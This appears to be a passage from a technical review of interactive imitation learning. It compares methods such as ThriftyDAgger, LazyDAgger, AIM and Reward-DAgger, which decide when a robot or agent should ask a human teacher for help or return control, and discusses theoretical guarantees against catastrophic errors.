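No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random requests were among the stronger methods and beat more sophisticated gates in several environments. Confidence scores did significantly better than the novelty detector in 10 environments. Counting first places exaggerates the inconsistency, because many of the 23 methods were close variants and a method that always came a close second would have no wins. Still, any new score should have to beat random requests.

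In this comparison, the teacher's answers helped the agent finish the task, but the agent didn't learn from them, so a different score might be better for collecting training data.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) examines another weakness of such tests. An uncertainty score can look useful across many tasks just by picking out those with little data, even if it doesn't help decide when to ask for help during a task. The paper repeats Römer and colleagues' study of choosing demonstrations and adds a baseline that counts how many demonstrations the policy has already had for each task, instead of estimating uncertainty. To test whether scores help within a task, it also disturbs the robot's inputs within each task and compares sending the most uncertain cases to a supervisor with sending random ones.

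Even within a single run, an uncertainty score can rise at the wrong time. In a driving example from Cai and colleagues, the score did not flag a safety violation and later triggered a request for help while the agent was driving correctly.

Danesh and colleagues also trained gates by trial and error with the real teacher and the test tasks to estimate how much better a gate could be. These gates did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. They usually worked best when given the raw observation as well as, or instead of, the policy's internal features and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only to do a task may not develop an easily readable signal of when it needs help.

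## Predicting failure, and handing control back to the agent

Uncertainty and predicted disagreement are only indirect signs that a task is going wrong, because an agent can succeed while uncertain or fail while confident. Since 2021, researchers have therefore also built gates that estimate the chance of failure or track the agent's progress.

In CBA, the teacher supplies one action per request, and the agent then goes back to testing its own state. But a teacher who takes over a robot arm by remote control may keep it for two seconds or for the rest of the task, so the system also needs a rule for when to return control to the agent.

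### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

SafeDAgger uses the same test in both directions, so when its prediction of disagreement hovers around the threshold, control flickers between agent and teacher.

Every switch takes time, because the teacher has to put down other work and understand the scene. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the teacher's burden as

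burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of teacher actions)

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, because every takeover involves a switch at the start and another at the end. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20. If L is 5, that is 120 against 40.

LazyDAgger makes takeovers fewer and longer. While the teacher is in control, the software compares the teacher's actions with what the agent would have done, so it doesn't have to rely on a prediction. It returns control to the agent only when the difference falls below a second threshold, lower than the one that triggers a takeover. The gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, prevents rapid switching, as it does in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

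In this invented example, the teacher takes over when the difference reaches 0.10. With two thresholds, the agent gets control back only after the difference falls below 0.04.

| Step | Difference | In control with one threshold | In control with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | Agent | Agent |
| 2 | 0.11 | Teacher | Teacher |
| 3 | 0.09 | Agent | Teacher |
| 4 | 0.12 | Teacher | Teacher |
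| 5 | 0.08 | Agent | Teacher |
| 6 | 0.03 | Agent | Teacher |
| 7 | 0.05 | Agent | Agent |

The single threshold causes four switches and two teacher actions, a burden of 4L + 2. The two thresholds cause two switches and five teacher actions, a burden of 2L + 5, which is lower if a switch takes longer than 1.5 actions. In practice the readings in the two columns would differ, because the state depends on who has been acting.

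LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the teacher's actions during a takeover, so that the demonstrations cover more of the surrounding states.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger switched 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger, and its policies performed at least as well. Its total burden on the supervisor was lower in the first task however long a switch took, but in the other two only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively. SafeDAgger might therefore be better for a supervisor who can switch quickly because they are already watching with a hand on the controls.

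Hoque and colleagues also tested the gates on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, after the policy had stopped learning. With SafeDAgger's gate, the robot succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, with 53 switches and 34 teacher actions in total. With LazyDAgger's, it succeeded in 8 of 10, with 21 switches and 43 teacher actions. LazyDAgger's two thresholds had the same value in this test, so a gap between them can't explain the improvement. LazyDAgger more likely did better because it used the teacher's real actions to decide when to return control, while SafeDAgger's network often ended takeovers too early.

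Choosing the thresholds also takes a lot of work, because each new setting means training again with the teacher. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unnecessary burden.

### Novelty, risk and a budget for requests

A fixed limit on disagreement ignores how much precision a step needs, and a novelty test misses steps that are familiar but risky. Both are problems when a robot has to thread a ring over a peg. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the agent ask for help when the state is novel or the agent's estimated chance of success is low.

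ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by the variance among the outputs of several networks, as EnsembleDAgger does. It estimates the chance of success with another network, Q, trained on both the agent's and the teacher's experience. The training target for Q is 1 in a state where the task is complete, and γ times Q's estimate for the next state otherwise, where γ is slightly below 1. The risk is 1 − Q.

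Because of γ, Q depends on the number of steps left as well as the probability of success. With γ = 0.99, an agent certain to finish in 10 steps has a Q of 0.90, but one certain to finish in 100 steps has a Q of 0.37. States early in a long task therefore look risky even when nothing is wrong, and a fixed rule such as "ask if the risk is above 0.5" would make the agent ask unnecessarily.

ThriftyDAgger takes its thresholds from the data instead. The user chooses a target rate, α, for how often the agent should ask, as a share of timesteps. The software then sets four thresholds:

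| Decision | Familiarity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher takes over if either test is met | Variance above its (1 − α) quantile | Risk above its (1 − α) quantile |
| Agent resumes if both tests are met | Difference from the teacher's action below its average | Risk below its median |

The quantiles and the median come from states the agent has already visited. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 such states, each takeover threshold lies just below the 100 highest values. Since either the novelty test or the risk test can trigger a request, the agent should ask for help in 1% to 2% of similar states. In a simulated peg task with the same α, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of timesteps and risk in 0.79%.

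This budget limits how often takeovers start, but not how long they last. The return rule is strict because, by definition, half of the agent's past states would fail the risk test. In successful training episodes of the peg task, the teacher chose about 42% of the actions.

The target rate α also doesn't depend on the agent's skill, so a new policy that needs constant help gets the same rate as a nearly finished one unless the user changes it. Hoque and colleagues suggest using a higher rate in training than in deployment, and a lower one at night, when fewer people are available.

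In the peg task, a person controlled the simulated robot from a keyboard. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Success without help | Success with help | Teacher actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 13.2 |
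| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |

ThriftyDAgger's policy was the best, but its teacher acted about twice as much as HG-DAgger's. More data alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the version without novelty also received a lot of teaching and did much worse. Still, the test can't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of using novelty.

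Hoque and colleagues then had ten people supervise three simulated robots on the same task while playing a card-matching game, which they stopped whenever a robot signaled for help. With HG-DAgger, participants did not play the game, because they had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in.

| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
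| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Teacher actions | 198.0 | 234.1 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
| Tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants also reported less frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. The study was small and covered only one task, but the differences in tasks completed and pairs found are large. The study is also better evidence about workload than counts of requests, because it measures what people got done in the time they got back.

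### Learning where the teacher would object

Cai and colleagues object that a gate based on novelty misses mistakes the agent keeps making in familiar states. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) trains a network to score how likely the teacher is to object to a given action. In each demonstrated state s, let a_T be the teacher's action and a_A the action the agent would now take. The main loss is

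average of [Q(s, a_T) + 1]² + average of f × [Q(s, a_A) − 1]²

where f is 1 if the squared difference between the two actions is above a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. The first part pushes the score of the teacher's own action towards −1. The second pushes the score of the agent's action towards +1 wherever the two differ.

Suppose ε is 0.04, the teacher steers at 0.1 and the agent would steer at 0.6. The squared difference is 0.25, so training pushes the agent's score towards +1. If the agent later learns to steer at 0.15, the squared difference is only 0.0025, so the second part of the loss disappears and the agent's score should fall towards −1.

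A further loss spreads these scores back in time:

average of [Q(s, a) − γ × (highest Q in the next state)]²

With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 in one state pulls the score of the state before it towards 0.9, and the one before that towards 0.81. The agent can therefore ask for help before it reaches a state where it tends to go wrong. Without this part, AIM's success rate on a driving task fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

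The teacher first watches two full runs and steps in as needed. After that, the agent hands control to the teacher whenever its score is above the 95th percentile of scores in the states it has visited. The teacher keeps control until the squared difference between the agent's and teacher's actions is no more than ε, which the software sets to the average squared difference on the teacher's data.

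Cai and colleagues say requests decline automatically because scores fall as the agent improves. I don't think falling scores alone explain this, since the threshold is a percentile of those same scores and falls with them. Requests probably decline because the agent's record includes difficult states it now avoids, and because takeovers get shorter as the agent agrees with the teacher sooner.

The AIM experiments used MetaDrive, a simulator in which a car has to reach its destination through heavy traffic and obstacles. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention. The policies then drove without help on roads they hadn't trained on.

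| Method | Success rate | Steps with the teacher in control | All training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.84 | – | – |
| AIM | 0.82 | 1,900 | 7,700 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.61 | 900 | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 2,000 | 9,500 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.33 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

AIM nearly matched its teacher. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is the most informative, because both methods had a similar number of demonstrations and a long period of practice. HG-DAgger's teacher has to watch every step, so its budget ran out after only 900 demonstrations. Counting every watched step is a reasonable way to measure attention, but the comparison doesn't show that HG-DAgger's demonstrations were worse. All the figures average the best version of the policy from each of five training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic.

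In a second task, a small maze of rooms with doors, AIM succeeded in 63% of runs, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 78% for the teacher.

No human took part in either test. The teacher was a trained network, and in the first two runs it stepped in exactly when the squared difference exceeded ε, which is the rule that AIM's score is trained to predict. A human driving instructor would tolerate many harmless differences and overlook some dangerous ones, so a score trained on a person's takeovers would have to fit a less regular pattern.

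### Watching the task instead of the policy

AIM and ThriftyDAgger must train their scores for each task and update them as the policy changes. Reward-DAgger, by Li and colleagues, avoids this by using Robometer-4B, a general-purpose reward model. This large network takes camera images and a written instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. It evaluates the scene, so it works with any policy, including one whose internal workings are hidden.

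The gate looks for two patterns in the estimates, using Spearman's rank correlation with time. This is 1 if progress rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and near 0 if it has no trend. The teacher takes over if either rule applies:

- **Drop:** over the last 75 steps, the correlation is below −0.9 and the latest estimate is at least 0.05 below the highest.
- **Plateau:** over the last 225 steps, the correlation is below 0.

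A robot that gradually pulls a part back out of its socket should trigger the first rule, and one that keeps missing a grasp should trigger the second. The minimum drop of 0.05 prevents false alarms from tiny fluctuations. Once either rule triggers, the teacher finishes the episode, so Reward-DAgger doesn't have to decide when to return control.

At the simulator's 20 steps a second, the two windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds, and neither rule can apply until its window is full. The drop rule is less suited to sudden accidents than its name suggests. If the estimate stays level except for one sudden fall, the correlation can't go below about −0.87, even when the fall is exactly in the middle of the window. The drop rule therefore needs a decline that continues for most of the window, and the plateau rule has to catch the other failures.

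Li and colleagues tested the gate on recorded runs of four simulated household tasks. Its best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task, higher than that of any baseline, including Diff-DAgger and logpZO. Settings that trigger earlier are less accurate. In one task, the gate reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 when it triggered an average of 22% of the way through failed episodes, and 0.95 when it triggered 39% of the way through.

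Gate settings tuned on one task didn't transfer reliably to others, but settings tuned on three tasks together worked about as well on a fourth as settings tuned for it directly, apart from a small delay. Li and colleagues therefore tuned the gate on four simulated tasks and used the same settings everywhere else.

One experiment used a real robot arm with a large pretrained policy and a human teacher. In each of two rounds, the policy trained on another 1,500 steps of the teacher's corrections. The table shows how often the policy then succeeded without help, with 20 trials per cell.

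| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Picking up a marker and putting it in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Putting bread from a toaster into a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Removing two objects from a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Twenty trials are too few to rank the methods on any one task. ThriftyDAgger leads on the bread task by one success, 10 to 9. Reward-DAgger's 80% at stacking is 16 successes, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 58% to 92%.

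Across the four tasks, policies succeeded in 39 of 80 trials before training, 51 after Reward-DAgger, 44 after Diff-DAgger and 42 after ThriftyDAgger. Reward-DAgger's gain of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about the same size, so the method probably helped. Its lead of 9 points over Diff-DAgger could easily be due to chance. The simulated tests give firmer evidence of improvement because they used 100 trials for each policy and three training runs per method, but Reward-DAgger had the highest final success rate on only two of the four simulated tasks.

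The main drawback of this approach is that it responds only after there is evidence of failure. Li and colleagues describe it as "reactive rather than preemptive" and note that a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the gate responds. They say this limits its use where the risk is high or the damage is hard to undo. For example, a robot can try again if it fails to pick up a marker, but it can't undo dropping a glass.

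*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a gate that uses a model to predict what will happen next. One network learns how the agent's actions change the scene, so the system can simulate the policy before the robot moves. Another learns to recognise failure from the moments just before people stepped in during earlier runs. This second network's predictions therefore reflect what those people considered risky, including dangers they noticed too late.

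### Return on human effort

Success rates without help don't show how often a gate calls the teacher. Return on human effort combines the two. The original version, described earlier for robot fleets, divides the reward earned by the time teachers spend helping. Li and colleagues use a simpler one for single episodes:

return = (share of episodes that succeed with help available) / (1 + share of episodes with a takeover)

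If the teacher takes over in 8 of the robot's 20 runs and 18 runs succeed in total, the return is 0.9/1.4, or 0.643. That is the published figure for Reward-DAgger after two rounds of stacking, and no other combination of takeovers and successes in 20 runs gives it.

ThriftyDAgger's figure for the same task is 0.513, which corresponds to 20 successes and 19 takeovers. Reward-DAgger therefore has the higher return, although two of its runs failed and none of ThriftyDAgger's did. Someone who most wants to avoid failures might prefer ThriftyDAgger. These successes are partly hypothetical, because a person judged whether the teacher could still have rescued the task when the gate triggered.

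The formula can give very different systems the same score. An agent that never asks for help and fails half the time scores 0.5, and so does one that calls the teacher in every episode and always succeeds. Takeovers can at most halve the score, because the share of episodes with a takeover can't exceed 1. A two-second takeover also lowers the score as much as a one-minute takeover.

Hoque and colleagues explain that the fleet version adds 1 to the denominator only to avoid dividing by zero when nobody helps. The 1 makes little difference when there are thousands of timesteps of teaching. Values from the two formulas aren't comparable.

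### Timing the handover

A policy can sometimes learn more if it asks for help later. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a large robot policy that had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. They had the teacher take over at one of six fixed times and finish the task, then trained a separate copy of the policy for each time, using the same number of teacher actions. The trained policy succeeded in 42% of runs when the teacher had taken over immediately, and in 78% when the teacher had waited until step 80.

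The early takeovers used up much of the budget on opening the drawer, which the policy could already do. If the takeover comes too late, the demonstration starts after the robot has gone wrong and may leave out part of what it needs to learn. The best moment for training may also be too late for safety, as when a car asks for help with no time left to brake.

TimelyDAgger's gate measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in successful demonstrations, and requests a takeover when that distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is adjusted after each takeover. It falls if the teacher begins by undoing the robot's last movement, because the request came too late. It rises if the policy would have made the same first moves as the teacher, because the request came too early. Episodes without a takeover leave the threshold unchanged, even when the gate missed a failure.

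Zhao and colleagues compared TimelyDAgger with three alternatives, including Diff-DAgger, in 15 combinations of simulated tasks and policies, and it produced the best policy in 13. The teacher was a program assumed to be able to finish the task from any state, and the "human-gated" takeovers came from another program that reacted to failures. TimelyDAgger also did best at plugging in a real cable, but those figures come from selected sequences of 30 trials.

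The return of control has received less attention. In TimelyDAgger and Reward-DAgger, the teacher finishes the episode. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) sets separate thresholds for handing control to the teacher and returning it to the policy. It scores the current camera images and the policy's planned movements by comparing them with stored successful runs. The policy keeps control if both scores stay out of the worst 5% of scores from a separate set of successful demonstrations. To regain control, it must stay out of the worst 30% on both. A switch in either direction requires two consecutive decisions.

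AutoIntervene's handover was tested on a two-armed robot opening the lid of a box. In ten runs, the box was moved by 5 cm so that the robot missed. In all ten, AutoIntervene called the operator and returned control to the robot after the operator had fixed the problem. It did not interrupt any of ten ordinary runs.

Their adaptation of LazyDAgger called the operator in only 4 of the 10 disturbed runs and never gave control back, because the operator's and policy's actions stayed too different during the recovery. It also interrupted 8 of the 10 ordinary runs. RND-DAgger uses one novelty threshold in both directions, and control kept returning to the operator soon after the policy resumed. Making it wait longer before each return only delayed the next switch. These results support separate thresholds, but also show that they aren't enough if the score is a poor guide to recovery.

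Across seven real tasks, two rounds of AutoIntervene raised the average success rate from 30.9% to 80.0%, using about two minutes of operator control per task. When the operator chose the switching times instead, the rate reached 68.6% with about three minutes of control. Tang and Zhi suggest that operators kept control for too long and so recorded movements the policy could already perform. Manual switching did slightly better on two tasks.

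People may also step in late because they can't see what the robot is about to do. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, give the teacher a headset that draws the policy's next 1.5 seconds of movement in the real workspace. The teacher takes over if the planned path looks wrong and hands control back once it looks acceptable. With five episodes of corrections, a diffusion policy averaged 70.3% success across real tasks, compared with 44.0% using HG-DAgger. A large pretrained policy averaged 76.9%, compared with 57.8% using HG-DAgger.

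Part of this gain may come from training, since Jiang and colleagues also teach the policy to prefer the teacher's movements to the ones the teacher rejected. The preview solves the problem of reacting too late, but the teacher has to watch constantly, which agent-gated methods were meant to avoid.

Some systems try to correct a problem themselves before they ask a person for help. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), the robot pauses when its failure score is too high, and a program chooses a correction based on the predicted type of failure. For a missed grasp, for example, the program moves the gripper slightly to one side before the policy resumes.

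In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model first rewords the instruction, for instance by naming the colour of the tool to pick up. A limited takeover is possible only after two confirmed physical failures at the same stage of the task, although a dropped object, a wrong grasp or an unsafe movement can justify one sooner.

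## Why the agent is supervised early in learning

A CBA agent cannot act on its own at first, because its starting thresholds make every state fail both tests. It makes most of its requests for demonstrations in the first few minutes, and soon afterwards it chooses most of its actions itself. Three claims support this arrangement on safety grounds. First, an early policy makes the most mistakes, so a request is most likely to prevent one then. Second, an agent that follows the teacher's actions stays in states for which it has data. Third, an agent that is not allowed to act by default has to show that it is ready before it can do harm.

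### Early requests and early mistakes

A request for a demonstration prevents a mistake only if the agent would otherwise have chosen wrongly. If an early policy is wrong in 40% of the states where the agent asks, 100 requests prevent about 40 mistakes, compared with about five for a later policy that is wrong in 5% of the states where it asks.

The driving experiment fits this, since the CBA agent had fewer collisions during training than the corrections-only agent (188 versus 278). But Chernova and Veloso report only totals, so we can't tell when the difference arose. The experiment also leaves out the stage when the agent would probably have driven worst, because every method began with 300 demonstrations during which the teacher drove.

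Fewer mistakes don't always mean less danger. A robot that can't yet cross a room won't reach the stairs on the far side. Once it can cross nine times out of ten, it will often reach the stairs and could fall, perhaps because it has very little data about them. The risk of a serious accident may therefore be highest in the middle of training. The claim about early mistakes is a good reason to begin with close supervision, but not to withdraw it on a fixed schedule.

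### Staying in familiar states

An imitator's errors compound because each one can take it further from its training data. Suppose a new policy has a 10% chance at each step of leaving the states that the teacher has demonstrated. Its chance of staying within them for 20 steps alone is 0.9^20, or 12%. If a confidence gate prevents four out of five of these errors, the chance rises to 0.98^20, or 67%. A mature policy with a 1% chance of leaving at each step would have an 82% chance without a gate.

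The drawback of this protection is that an agent that never leaves the teacher's path never sees how to get back to it, which is why the Super Mario agent got stuck against obstacles. CBA reduces this problem because the agent makes some of its requests from states that its own choices led to, where the teacher can show it how to recover. This works well unless the agent's first wrong step does damage that the teacher can't repair.

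### Refusing autonomy by default

Until there is evidence that a new agent can act correctly, CBA's starting values keep it from moving while the teacher is absent or distracted. If the agent could act until someone objected, the teacher would have to notice every mistake.

However, the requirements for acting without the teacher are modest. The agent must pass two tests that it calculates from the demonstrations it has received. A decision boundary with no recorded errors gets a confidence threshold of zero, so a lack of evidence makes it easier for the agent to act alone. Under the stricter rules in the theory below, the agent acts only as far as the evidence supports it.

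### Acting only where plausible teachers agree

Most theory about imitation learning assumes that the task restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) sought guarantees for an agent whose task never restarts.

The agent starts with a list of policies that the teacher might be following, each with a prior weight. Each policy gives a probability to every action. Whenever the teacher acts, the agent raises the weights of the policies that made that action likely. It then ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every policy above it. With α = 0.1 and weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the agent keeps only the top two, because the third policy's weight is about 8% of the top three's combined weight of 0.98.

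For each action, the agent takes the lowest probability that any remaining policy gives it. These minimums often add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the teacher with the probability left over. Suppose it can go left or right:

| Two remaining policies (left, right) | Goes left | Goes right | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
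| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An ordinary classifier could report 50% confidence in both of the last two rows, but this agent asks the teacher only when the policies disagree. If they all predict that the teacher chooses at random which way to go round a post, the agent chooses at random too, so it wouldn't keep asking.

As long as the teacher's true policy is among those the agent keeps, the agent never gives an action a higher probability than the teacher would. If the teacher never takes some action, the minimum for that action is 0, so the agent never takes it either. Requests raise an action's total probability because the teacher may take that action when asked. In the first row, if (0.9, 0.1) is the true policy, the total chance of going right is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with the teacher's 0.1. In general, if the agent asks with probability θ, an action's total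 probability is at most 1 + θ times the teacher's. These factors multiply over many steps, so the agent stays close to the teacher's behaviour only if its requests become rare.

Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. If |A| is the number of actions and w the prior weight of the teacher's true policy, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (|A|/α³) × (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the agent can't go on asking at any fixed rate for ever, although it may never stop completely.

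The proof assumes that the true policy is on the agent's list. The chance that the agent ever drops the true policy is at most α/w, so the programmer has to set α much smaller than w, which nobody knows in advance. The comparison with the teacher's behaviour also requires that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. The model doesn't include waiting, since the teacher supplies the action within the same timestep.

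The bound is extremely loose. With two actions, 1,000 equally weighted policies and a 1% chance of dropping the true one, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001. The bound is then about 4.8 × 10^19, which would allow the agent to ask at every step for that many steps.

The agent did far better in a small simulation, in which it recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Its list held about half a million policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked 487 times on average, or in about 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation. No client left. The true policy was on the list by design, so the simulation doesn't test the main assumption.

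The theory also gives a reason to start with a block of demonstrations because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, these raise the weight of the true policy before the agent acts. If each demonstration halved the weight on the other policies, ten would take the true policy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. At the same 1% risk, the limit would fall by a factor of 50 billion to about 10^9, though that is still useless as a forecast.

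Another of their theorems limits how likely a bad event is under the agent, based on how likely it is under the teacher. With the 1,000 policies above and a task of 100 steps, the limit drops below 100% only for events with a probability below about 10^(−34 million) under the teacher. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for things the teacher would never do.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

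In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address irreparable errors, which they call catastrophes. These include vehicle crashes and serious medical errors as well as larger disasters. Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, because an agent can make up for early losses by performing well later. But it can't make up for a fatal crash, and an agent with a 0.1% chance of crashing at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

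They therefore multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step and compare the product with the teacher's. The agent can't learn about these errors by making them, and a gate like Reward-DAgger's, which waits for signs of failure, responds too late. What the agent can do is apply the teacher's answers to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If s is the current state and s′ one where the teacher has answered, they assume that

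|safety of the teacher's action for s − safety of the teacher's action for s′, taken in s| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

where safety is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and L is a constant. If L is 0.01 per centimetre, reusing an answer from 2 cm away adds at most 2 percentage points of risk. The assumption fails if a tiny change in the features can turn a safe action into a fatal one, as at the edge of a staircase, unless the features also represent which side of the edge the robot is on.

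The agent keeps weights on a set of candidate policies. At randomly chosen steps, it asks the teacher for the correct action and lowers the weights of the policies that gave a different one. At the other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the action that policy would take. Before acting, it finds the nearest recorded state in which the teacher chose that same action. If that state is too far from the current one, it asks the teacher instead.

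CBA measures the distance to the nearest demonstration of any action, which is a weaker test than measuring the distance to the nearest demonstration of the proposed action. Suppose the distance threshold is 3, and the current state is 0.5 from a demonstration of "forward" and 6 from the nearest demonstration of "left". If the classifier wrongly proposes "left", CBA's distance test accepts it, but the stricter test rejects it. Changing CBA to use the stricter test would take a line or two of code.

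The agent needs both the weights, which limit how many mistakes it makes, and the distance test, which limits how much risk each mistake adds. Plaut and colleagues prove that no method can succeed in every case. Their proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own right action. An answer in one section gives no information about the next, so the agent must either keep asking or guess. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its teacher never causes one. The positive result requires the teacher's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

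Under those conditions, both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the total added risk of catastrophe go to zero as the task gets longer. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026), the share of steps with requests falls faster. The table sets all constants to 1, ignores logarithms and assumes a task of a million steps. It shows how the guarantees depend on the number of features, but doesn't predict how any real robot would perform.

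| Features | Requests, 2024 | Added risk, 2024 | Requests, 2025 | Added risk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 46% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 53% | 53% |

With four features, as in the highway task, the agent would still ask the teacher at a quarter of its steps, because the number of answers needed to cover the feature space grows exponentially with the number of features.

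The 2025 paper's main advance is to require that the agent also do its task well, without ever being reset. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, an agent that learns by trial and error can only guess which to take. Judging the agent only from where it ends up would not reveal a bad choice, because an agent stuck with low reward may be doing as well as anyone could from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore compare the agent's total reward with what the teacher would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also keeps the difference between the two small relative to the length of the task.

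They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it needs perfect distance measurements, full state information and a great deal of computation. Its agent also starts with no data, and they expect that an initial set of demonstrations could improve the bounds considerably.

### Stopping has to be safe

All of this assumes that the agent can safely stop and ask for help. For a car at speed, stopping in its lane may be more dangerous than carrying on. Suppose an uncertain action has a 1% chance of causing a collision and a sudden stop has a 3% chance. Stopping to ask then triples the risk, however good the teacher's answer is. CBA's gate doesn't account for this difference, because it tests only the agent's confidence and how far its current state is from the demonstration data.

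Supervision doesn't have to involve pauses, though. The teacher drove throughout the 300 demonstrations that began the driving experiment. Once control alternates, the agent needs a fallback that is safe in motion, such as slowing down or keeping its distance from the car in front until the teacher responds. If no such action exists, the agent has to ask for help early enough for the teacher to take over while the agent is still moving.

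*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows how much depends on this fallback. Its agent has no teacher. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy, which works well in familiar states, or abstains and earns zero. Losses have no upper limit, but they grow at a limited rate as states become less familiar.

The most direct theoretical argument for early caution is that an agent that always acts on its first step has an infinite expected loss in some tasks, if extremely unfamiliar states are common enough to make the average distance from familiar states infinite. The argument assumes that damage has no upper limit, which is implausible for a small robot arm. With small changes, the proof also applies to an agent that abstains for a fixed number of steps and then acts without checking the state. It therefore supports a distance test at every stage, which a short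 period of supervision can't replace.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution alone has limits. If every state is far from the familiar ones, the agent cannot safely find out whether acting would be beneficial, and it learns nothing by abstaining. A CBA agent in the same position can learn from the teacher's answer, but without a teacher it would remain idle indefinitely.

### The teacher has to be there, attentive and right

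Agent gating works fairly well when a teacher is slow to respond. Chernova and Veloso say that each robot is robust to periods of neglect because it refuses to act in low-confidence states. But neglect is still a problem when an agent is confident and wrong, because it keeps acting whether or not anyone is watching.

In a teacher-gated method, safety depends on the teacher's continuous attention, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a nearly finished policy is similar, because the policy behaves correctly for long stretches and makes a few mistakes at unpredictable moments.

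Requests alert the teacher, who can do other work between them instead of watching the agent, as in the ThriftyDAgger study. But in CBA, requests only partly remove the need to watch. Watching is easiest early in learning, when frequent requests keep the teacher involved. It is hardest, and most needed, towards the end, when requests are rare and most of the remaining demonstrations are corrections of confident mistakes, which the teacher has to spot without any signal.

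The teacher may also be wrong. The guarantees above compare the agent with its teacher, so an agent that imitates a dangerous driver well will drive dangerously. If each of the teacher's answers has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, 500 answers have a 39% chance of causing it at least once. Requests also come disproportionately from difficult states, where the teacher probably makes more mistakes than usual. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses should have a teacher who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to use the system. This condition is reasonable for surgery or public roads but much stricter than necessary for sorting balls.

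### A gate with the policy's blind spots

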